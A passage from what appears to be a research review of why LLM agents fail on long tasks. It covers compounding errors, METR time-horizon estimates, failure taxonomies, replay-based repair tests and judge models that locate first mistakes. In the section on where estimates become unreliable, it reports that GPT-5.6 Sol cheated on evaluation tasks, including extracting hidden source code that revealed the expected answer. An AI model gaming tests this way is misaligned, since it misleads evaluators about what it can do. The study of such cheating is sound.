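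They found a similar problem in ALFWorld. When Jev held a dirty knife and had to put a clean one in the drawer, it favoured going straight to the drawer, which the task mentions, over going to the sink, which the task doesn't mention. When code showed what each command would lead to, the share of games Jev solved rose from 31% to 87%. These were complete games rather than single frozen choices, so the fix also works on longer tasks. However, it needs an exact copy of the environment to look ahead in, and an agent running a shop has no such copy of how customers will behave next month.

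### Limits of the method

A correct probe answer doesn't prove that the model used the fact when it acted. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on files whose locks changed during the task, and found that a model's answer about the state and its next action depended on different parts of the prompt. GPT-6.1 named the expected sub-goal in only 35.2% of situations but chose the right action in 95.3%, so its decisions evidently don't depend on stating the sub-goal as the researchers defined it.

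Other methods of testing what a model knows have their own problems. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the model's written reasoning, checking whether the values it calculates for its options identify the best one and then whether it chooses that option. This works only if the model writes out its reasoning, and only as far as that reasoning is reliable. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines the model's internals and could still recover the relevant information from the layers where the action takes shape, which suggests that the model had the information but failed to use it. Li and colleagues can't make that kind of claim, because they observed only answers and actions.

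Some of the errors that Li and colleagues recorded after a model had read the facts correctly may depend on where the right action appeared in the list of options. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the same options turns many more correct choices into wrong ones than asking again in the same order. Li and colleagues prepared reordered copies of their questions but didn't analyse them. Yang and colleagues averaged over several orders, so their results on Jev are less vulnerable to this problem.

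The results are also weak evidence of how reasoning models fail in general, because GPT-6.1 was the only one tested. Other evidence suggests that reasoning narrows the gap between knowing and acting. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorted models' answers into four similar cells, including on tasks that always required an outside tool. It took the share of cases in which a model knew it needed the tool but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it acted correctly without knowing. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of a large Qwen3 model and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

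Nearly all the situations are simulated, and each test covers only one choice. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and also found that wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest class of fault, at 42%, so the pattern isn't confined to single-choice tests. But error counts don't show how serious each kind of error is. In the TextWorld simulator, 20% of the fast systems' errors after misreading a fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of their errors after reading the facts correctly.

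*STOCKTAKE* (2026) tries to measure that loss in a setting much like the shop, where demand can shift without announcement. It compares the agent with an ideal manager who sees only what the agent sees and has to infer the shift from the same sales. If the ideal manager knew about the shift, an evaluator couldn't tell how much the agent lost by not noticing it and how much by noticing but ordering badly. An agent that ignores the signs scores 0, and one that matches the ideal manager scores 1. Separate measures record how long the agent takes to notice the change and how often it then acts on what it has inferred.

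## How errors build up as tasks get longer

An agent running a shop for six months makes hundreds of decisions, so it will probably make even a rare mistake at some point. The simplest explanation of why agents fail at long tasks is therefore that they have more chances to go wrong. Long tasks can also produce failures that short ones never would, such as forgetting an instruction from weeks ago, and better accuracy on single steps might not prevent those.

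### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To find the length that the agent completes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
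|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score but lets the agent get ten times as far. By the same formula, an agent that looks nearly perfect can be unreliable. If the shop's agent makes one decision a day and gets 99% of them right, it has only a 16% chance of getting through 180 days without a mistake.

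An agent can recover from some mistakes, though. If it orders 208 units instead of 280 and notices the next day, it can order the other 72. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, each step ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, that is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, up from 69, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

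### From steps to human time

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by the time a skilled person would need. In Ord's model, the agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. The agent then has a half-life T, like a radioactive atom, and completes a task of length t with probability

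S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a constant failure rate that completes half of the tasks of length T completes a quarter of those twice as long. Its success rate on tasks of length t is S(t) = 0.5^(t/T). Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322T, so the task length it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of T. For 99% reliability, the length should be about a seventieth of T.

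Ord's data came from METR, which proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times (using the geometric mean). Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

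success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. A horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

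### A prediction that failed

The constant-hazard model fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The model did not fit Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR (2026) estimated at 289 minutes on the original set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 110 to 1,268. This predicts an 80% horizon of 289 × 0.322 = 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

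One possible reason is that the hazard isn't constant. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which the hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With κ = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer but still too long.

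Another possible reason is the way METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

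Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon predicted by the constant-hazard model would be about 60 minutes, compared with an estimate of 54, and the gap would almost disappear. This is the best case for the constant-hazard model, because a single curve may not have both effects and METR found that most models were less sensitive to the choice of curve than Opus 4.6. But that choice could still explain a good part of the gap.

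The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. So nobody can tell from these data how long a task an agent can complete 99 times out of 100.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The hazard can also seem to fall across a set of tasks when it doesn't fall within any of them. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and the hazard is constant in each group. Across the whole set, the agent's success rate is 50% on tasks of about 83 minutes and 80% on tasks of about 14 minutes. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.17, instead of the 0.32 that a single constant hazard would give, because at 83 minutes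 the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks and its successes are nearly all on easy ones.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and METR's data show large differences in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

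Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. The ratio is 0.09 for Opus 4.5, so Hamilton's result doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

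Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, so an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at the shorter task as once at the longer one. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successes at the one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is longer than two hours.

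Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the equivalent task was clearly longer. It was clearly shorter for the five leading models in the original release, including Opus 4.5. This suggests a rising hazard. The evidence is weaker in METR's newer release, where the result held for three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison between separate batches of runs. It held for none of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

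It also depends on the assumption that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't test. Difficulty for agents may instead grow faster than the time a task takes people. To check, an evaluator would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

### Where the estimates become unreliable

Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, requires enough tasks that it fails, and METR has few long ones. Of the 228 tasks in the version from January 2026, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes over 30 hours. With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just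 over 7, mostly because of its high scores on a few research tasks.

Cheating was a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
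|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting those runs as failures makes sense for measuring what the model achieves within the rules, but it doesn't show whether the model would have made a mistake in an honest attempt.

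METR added no models to its public list of horizons between May and the start of September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer, rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for the model's 50% horizon, but it tests the model without a chain of thought and on a different set of tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra is worse than Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours. Horizons vary greatly even with METR's own method, and METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.

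### Carrying out a plan already supplied

Time horizons reflect every kind of error without separating them. Sinha and colleagues isolated errors in carrying out a plan by giving models a task that needs almost no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which word to look up at each turn), any failure must come from carrying out the plan.

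All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. In the simple compounding model, a 50% chance of no errors after 15 steps implies an accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below the models' first-turn accuracy.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so one wrong total didn't make all the later updates count as wrong. If the total should be 50 but the model has 40, and the next number is 7, then 47 counts as a correct update. The drop in accuracy therefore means the models were making new errors more often.

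To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a completely correct history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with a correct history. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, including for the large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from next-word prediction, because a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

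This contradicts the assumption behind pⁿ that steps are independent. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate until its first error and 95% accurate afterwards. The formula still gives its chance of a perfect run, but it underestimates how many errors follow the first one, and so how much the agent would have to repair.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that the researchers tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the text, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each turn. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped the models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their own answers didn't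 fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. When they had to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps, though the steps don't strictly depend on one another, because a model can add numbers in any order.

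Sinha and colleagues see the same kind of failure in the Tower of Hanoi experiments. But success at adding numbers doesn't guarantee success at real work, where the agent has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. The researchers did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld. Real runs are harder to interpret because someone has to work out which mistakes led to others.

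### Failures that grow with length

An agent that makes no arithmetic errors can still lose track of what it is supposed to be doing. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) describes an agent with access to a database that is told never to touch the payment records. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index from those records, even though the instruction is still in its context.

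Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Success rates held up fairly well at first, then dropped sharply at a point that differed between the four settings. If errors simply compounded with each step, the decline should be smoother. But each extension could add several steps, so the sharp drop doesn't prove there is a new kind of failure.

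The researchers sorted failures into seven categories, and a run could belong to more than one.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change or an error signal |
| Instruction | It misunderstands an unclear or partly read request |
| False assumption | It acts on something it never checked |
| Planning error | It chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its text |
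| History error accumulation | It builds on an earlier mistake |
| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in its text |

They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but the evidence for the change is weaker than the evidence that such failures are common, because the paper's main breakdown compares the four settings rather than short and long tasks. Some of the change also follows from the definitions, since an agent can't run out of room for earlier information until a task is long enough to fill it.

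A judge model did most of the sorting, and the researchers checked it on 40 failed runs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the judge and one of them. The judge therefore reproduced that expert's labels well, but another expert would have labelled a fair number of runs differently. Forty runs are very few for seven categories, and too few to show whether the judge was as accurate on the longest runs as on shorter ones.

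### Separating accumulation from other failures

Sinha and colleagues' task shows that accumulated errors alone can ruin a long run, because the models could do every step and had the whole plan. Self-conditioning makes the problem worse because early errors make later ones more likely. Forgetting the rule about payment records is a different kind of error. The agent would pass a test of that rule at the start of the run, and its accuracy on the other steps is a poor guide to whether it will follow the rule hundreds of steps later.

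An evaluator could separate these causes by testing each step on its own with a correct history. If an agent is 99% accurate on each of 69 steps, compounding predicts that it will complete about half of its full runs, or more if it can repair mistakes. If it completes only 20%, something besides compounding is lowering its success rate. The evaluator can then repeat the full runs but correct each mistake in the history as it happens, without counting the corrections as successes. If the agent's accuracy on later steps returns to 99%, its earlier errors were causing the drop. If not, the length of the run is the more likely cause, either because the agent handles long texts badly or because it has lost track of something it needs.

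METR's data can't provide this breakdown because they contain only final results, and no task appears at two lengths. Even the test with corrected histories would miss some bad plans. The shop's agent could choose correctly on every ordinary day and still spend the rent money on 2,800 units. One bad decision is enough to cause that failure, and the run only has to last until the rent is due.

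## Finding the first mistake in a long run

When the shop closes after six months, the record of the run may contain hundreds of orders, payments and stock checks. An evaluator who wants to know why it closed can name the type of failure or look for the step where the run went wrong. Naming the type is quicker but doesn't show what caused the failure.

### Naming the type of failure

Researchers at UC Berkeley developed MAST, a list of 14 ways systems of language-model agents fail. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe its three groups: faults in the system's design (such as losing the conversation history), misalignment between agents (such as failing to ask for clarification), and faulty verification (such as accepting a wrong result). In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues instead link failures to missing skills.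 They analysed around 10,000 runs by seven models and distinguished failures of action and planning, of monitoring, and of evaluating the outcome.

AgentErrorTaxonomy sorts errors by the agent module where they arise. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that such work used short or synthetic tasks. The six groups that Albayaydh and colleagues drew from 27 papers cover tool calls, planning, decline over long tasks, coordination, safety, and measurement problems, which are faults in the tests rather than the agents.

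The shop agent never checked whether its delivery had arrived. This mistake might count as a verification failure in MAST, a monitoring failure in TRACE and a planning failure in the synthesis.

A label can also appear in runs that succeed. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents investigated IT outages, and found that "incorrect verification" predicted failure best. But *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which covers the same three models, reports that label in 50% of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs and 94% of its failed ones. The link with failure also follows partly from the label's definition, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has nearly always checked it badly, whatever caused the error.

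Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labels based only on the record of a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Telling them apart requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.

### The repair test

Researchers call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have made the run succeed. In the shop, an evaluator could go back to the day when the agent assumed a delivery had arrived, make it order 280 units, and let it carry on. If the shop then stays open, the missing order was a decisive error.

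Annotators often apply this definition without running anything. Those who labelled the runs for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) judged from the record alone, after seeing suggestions from three models. Such judgements can be unreliable. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 failures from Who&When, a widely used set of 184 failed runs, and considered the human label uncertain in 14. In nine of these the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes, and in seven there was no clear error at the labelled step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in the same set, a content filter had stopped the model and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer that no agent had given.

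Ma and colleagues automated the repair test. A model splits the failed run wherever the agents changed their plan, proposes a faulty step in each part, and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The agents continue from there. These repairs turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% with a different agent system on mathematics problems. In some runs, several different repairs each worked, so no single step was decisive. A failed repair proves little unless the agents carried it out, and the test confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the proposed diagnoses.

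A repair that succeeds may just be lucky, because an agent can do better on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore added a placebo. They restore the situation before the suspected step, replace one action and let the agent finish five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

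In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed to send a complete e-mail. The table shows how different models diagnosed this failure.

| Model | Correction | Success after correction | Success after placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Rewrites the e-mail at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Looks up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
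| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Changes a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Grok and Claude placed the fault nine steps apart, and both corrections helped. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked at least one of them wrong.

Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average of the 13 models, at +51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of picking the step that other models favoured, but it ranked eighth at repairing runs, which suggests that picking the popular step and knowing what to do there are different abilities.

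The test also depends on restoring the situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. The copies agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

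They add that correcting an agent's history doesn't undo what it has done. Suppose that after two weeks the evaluator deletes the delivery that never happened from the shop agent's notes, but leaves the stockroom empty. The shop may still close, even though the false belief was the cause. To measure the belief's full effect, the evaluator has to restart the run from a point before the agent acted on it.

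Many failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks. In the others, the labelled step was usually where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step scores well without using anything else in the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on one test, picking the last step that contained any written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of an ability to diagnose failures. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, its causal repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

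### Judging a step without hindsight

In the largest step-by-step study of long runs, Rahman and colleagues looked for the first point where the agent did something it should have known was wrong. They examined 2,518 runs: 1,851 computer tasks in a terminal, 565 software engineering tasks and 102 biological data analysis tasks. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

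A step is an error only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision, in thought or action, rather than just read something. The decision must be wrong given the evidence available at the time. And it must lead the agent away from any path that could still solve the task.

The second condition rules out judging a decision by hindsight. If the shop's agent orders 280 units because sales have always been 20 a day, and a festival then doubles demand, the shelf goes empty but the order wasn't an error. If the agent had already read an announcement of the festival, the same order would have been an error.

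The third condition is too strict if read literally, because no run could recover from an error that made success impossible. Rahman and colleagues allow recovery when a later step offsets the mistake, so they must mean something weaker. They instructed judge models to look for a step that leads in an incorrect direction and "directly contributes to a wrong outcome". This reintroduces some hindsight, since nobody can tell what contributed to the outcome without knowing what happened next.

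This "first mistake" also differs from a decisive error. In 37 of 88 runs, the model used as an annotator in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced the origin of the failure to an earlier step than the one humans had labelled "decisive".

Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, which is good for such long records. Their judgments may not have been fully independent, because the annotation screen for the science runs showed suggestions from judge models, though annotators had instructions to verify these themselves. A third person settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved.

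The labels for all the other steps in the software and terminal runs came from existing datasets, which the team checked. In one of these, *CodeTracer* (2026), two people annotated only 15% of the runs. Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 runs from the whole collection for TRAVERSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can find the first mistake.

### Root errors and cascade errors

A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted 6,967 errors from the software and terminal runs into ten families. It also marked each one as a root error, which is new, or a cascade error, which results from an earlier error. The last column below is the number of errors in each family multiplied by the share that were root errors.

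| Family | Share of all errors | Share that are roots | Root errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Metacognition | 4.3% | 19% | 60 |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

(The other four families make up the remaining 7.7%.)

Action errors, especially invalid commands and repeated actions, are the most common, but about two-thirds of them result from earlier errors. An agent that wrongly believes a program is installed may issue five commands that all fail. Counting errors would make the agent look unable to write commands, though its only original mistake was the false belief. Errors of reasoning, memory and environment are mostly root errors.

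Reasoning and planning account for 46% of first mistakes and action for 24%, although action accounts for 45% of errors overall. This supports the conclusion by Rahman and colleagues that "what fails most is not what causes failure". Their conclusion is only partly right, however, because the action family is so large that it still contains more root errors than any other.

The reasoning family includes false assumptions, invented facts and misread goals as well as wrong deductions and circular arguments. Many of these errors are false premises, but other false premises are counted in other families. A wrong guess about the operating system goes under tools and environment, and a "memory" of a step that never happened goes under memory. The 10.8% therefore does not measure either the share of errors due to bad reasoning or the share due to false beliefs.

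### After the first mistake

An agent that had made its first mistake still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. This figure and the other totals that Rahman and colleagues give divide the 2,518 runs into four groups.

| | Mistake found | No mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 810 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

The study's findings about first mistakes don't cover the 588 runs in the bottom-right cell, 43% of all failures, because the annotators found no single turning point in them. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, which may be true of many. For example, an agent running a shop could fail by ordering slightly too much every week, with no single order bad enough to count as a mistake. But a run would also end up in this cell if the annotators missed the mistake, or if the agent made reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

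The agents often didn't notice their mistakes. Judge models read the reasoning that followed each first mistake and found no acknowledgement of it in 38.5% of runs. When an agent did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake only about one time in seven. In 72.6% of runs they kept going, either taking new actions or declaring the task done.

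Failing to recover, not noticing, and carrying on occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, although the paper calls the three the "failure signature". If they were unrelated, all three would occur together in about 19% of runs (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). They therefore don't form a single pattern of failure, and the difference between domains helps explain why.

In software engineering, agents failed to notice 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. In computer use, they usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test shows a software agent that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the fix, while a terminal task may provide neither signal.

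Within each domain, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed (presumably this is above 72% because it covers only runs with readable reasoning). Computer-use agents recovered in 18% of cases when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. That fits the feedback explanation, but nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, so mistakes in the terminal tasks may have been harder to recover from. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery and cross-domain results "directional", and their draft still has placeholders for some of the analysis.

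Agents also fail to act on evidence of an error. In 72% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases.

About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs in the larger study ended on a step that looked correct. This is less alarming than it sounds, because runs without a labelled mistake count as ending on a correct step by definition, and they make up over 40% of the failures.

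### Errors come in streaks

In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. These two figures imply how many steps are wrong in the long run. If π is that share, then

π = 0.404π + 0.030(1 − π)

because every wrong step follows either a wrong step or a correct one. Solving this gives π = 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%. A streak of errors ends at each step with probability 1 − 0.404 = 0.596, so its average length is 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps.

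| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error rate after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Implied share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Implied average streak | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

The error rates in Rahman and colleagues' training data are close to these estimates. In that data, 737 of 17,117 software steps (4.3%) and 6,257 of 57,622 terminal steps (10.9%) were wrong.

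Because errors cluster, more runs are free of errors than the simple compounding formula would give. If 4.8% of steps went wrong independently, only 23% of 30-step runs would have no errors. If the risk at each step until the first error were 3.0%, 40% would have none. In software engineering, 54% of runs (306 of 565) had no errors. Errors therefore probably also concentrate in certain runs, although differences in run length could explain part of the gap.

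This matters for the paper's claim that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same pattern, because most wrong steps would come from hard tasks, where the next step is likely to be wrong anyway. Sinha and colleagues showed that earlier errors have an effect by altering the history in their adding task, but nobody altered the history in these runs. The judge's labels are some evidence for the claim, since the share of errors labelled as roots fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

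A streak of 1.7 steps is also short. The agent's next step after an error is usually sound in itself but doesn't repair the damage. For example, the shop's agent can spend a week pricing its goods sensibly while it waits for a delivery that isn't coming.

### Asking a model to find the mistake

People can't read every long run, so developers would like models to do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six judge models the failed runs in TRAVERSE and asked them to find the first mistake in each. The table shows how often the judges named the exact step and, for software engineering, how often they came within three steps of it.

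| Judge model | Software engineering | Within three steps | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

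No judge found the exact step in even a third of the software or terminal runs. The science scores are higher, but they come from only 38 failed runs, and those runs averaged 12 steps, which gave the judges fewer steps to choose from. Human annotators don't always agree on the step, so 100% is an unrealistic target. Newer models may do better. Canale and Soulis tested several on repairing runs, but that is a different task and the scores aren't comparable.

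The paper says that models are much better at detecting that a run contains a mistake than at locating it. Its scores only weakly support this for software and terminal runs. They use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of runs with a mistake that get flagged). The best F1 in software engineering was 69.9%, from GPT-5.5. But 306 of the 600 runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would have 51% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67.5%. The other five models scored below that. In computer use, flagging every run would give 85.7%, and the best model got 88.2%. Science was the only area where the judges clearly did better than flagging every run.

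The judges also erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of its flags were false. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs. A developer who switched from one judge to the other could see a very different apparent failure rate even if the agent stayed the same.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or wrong. Because most steps are correct, the model could learn to label them all correct. To discourage this, the researchers multiplied the share of correct steps recognised by the share of errors caught, so a model that called everything correct would earn 1 × 0 = 0 for its step labels. Averaging the two shares would have given it (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. They report that Scout located first mistakes better than the large judges in 258 held-out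 runs, and also in the science tasks, which were not part of its training.

They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. The table compares the success of Scout's choices with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and with the average success of a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
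| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

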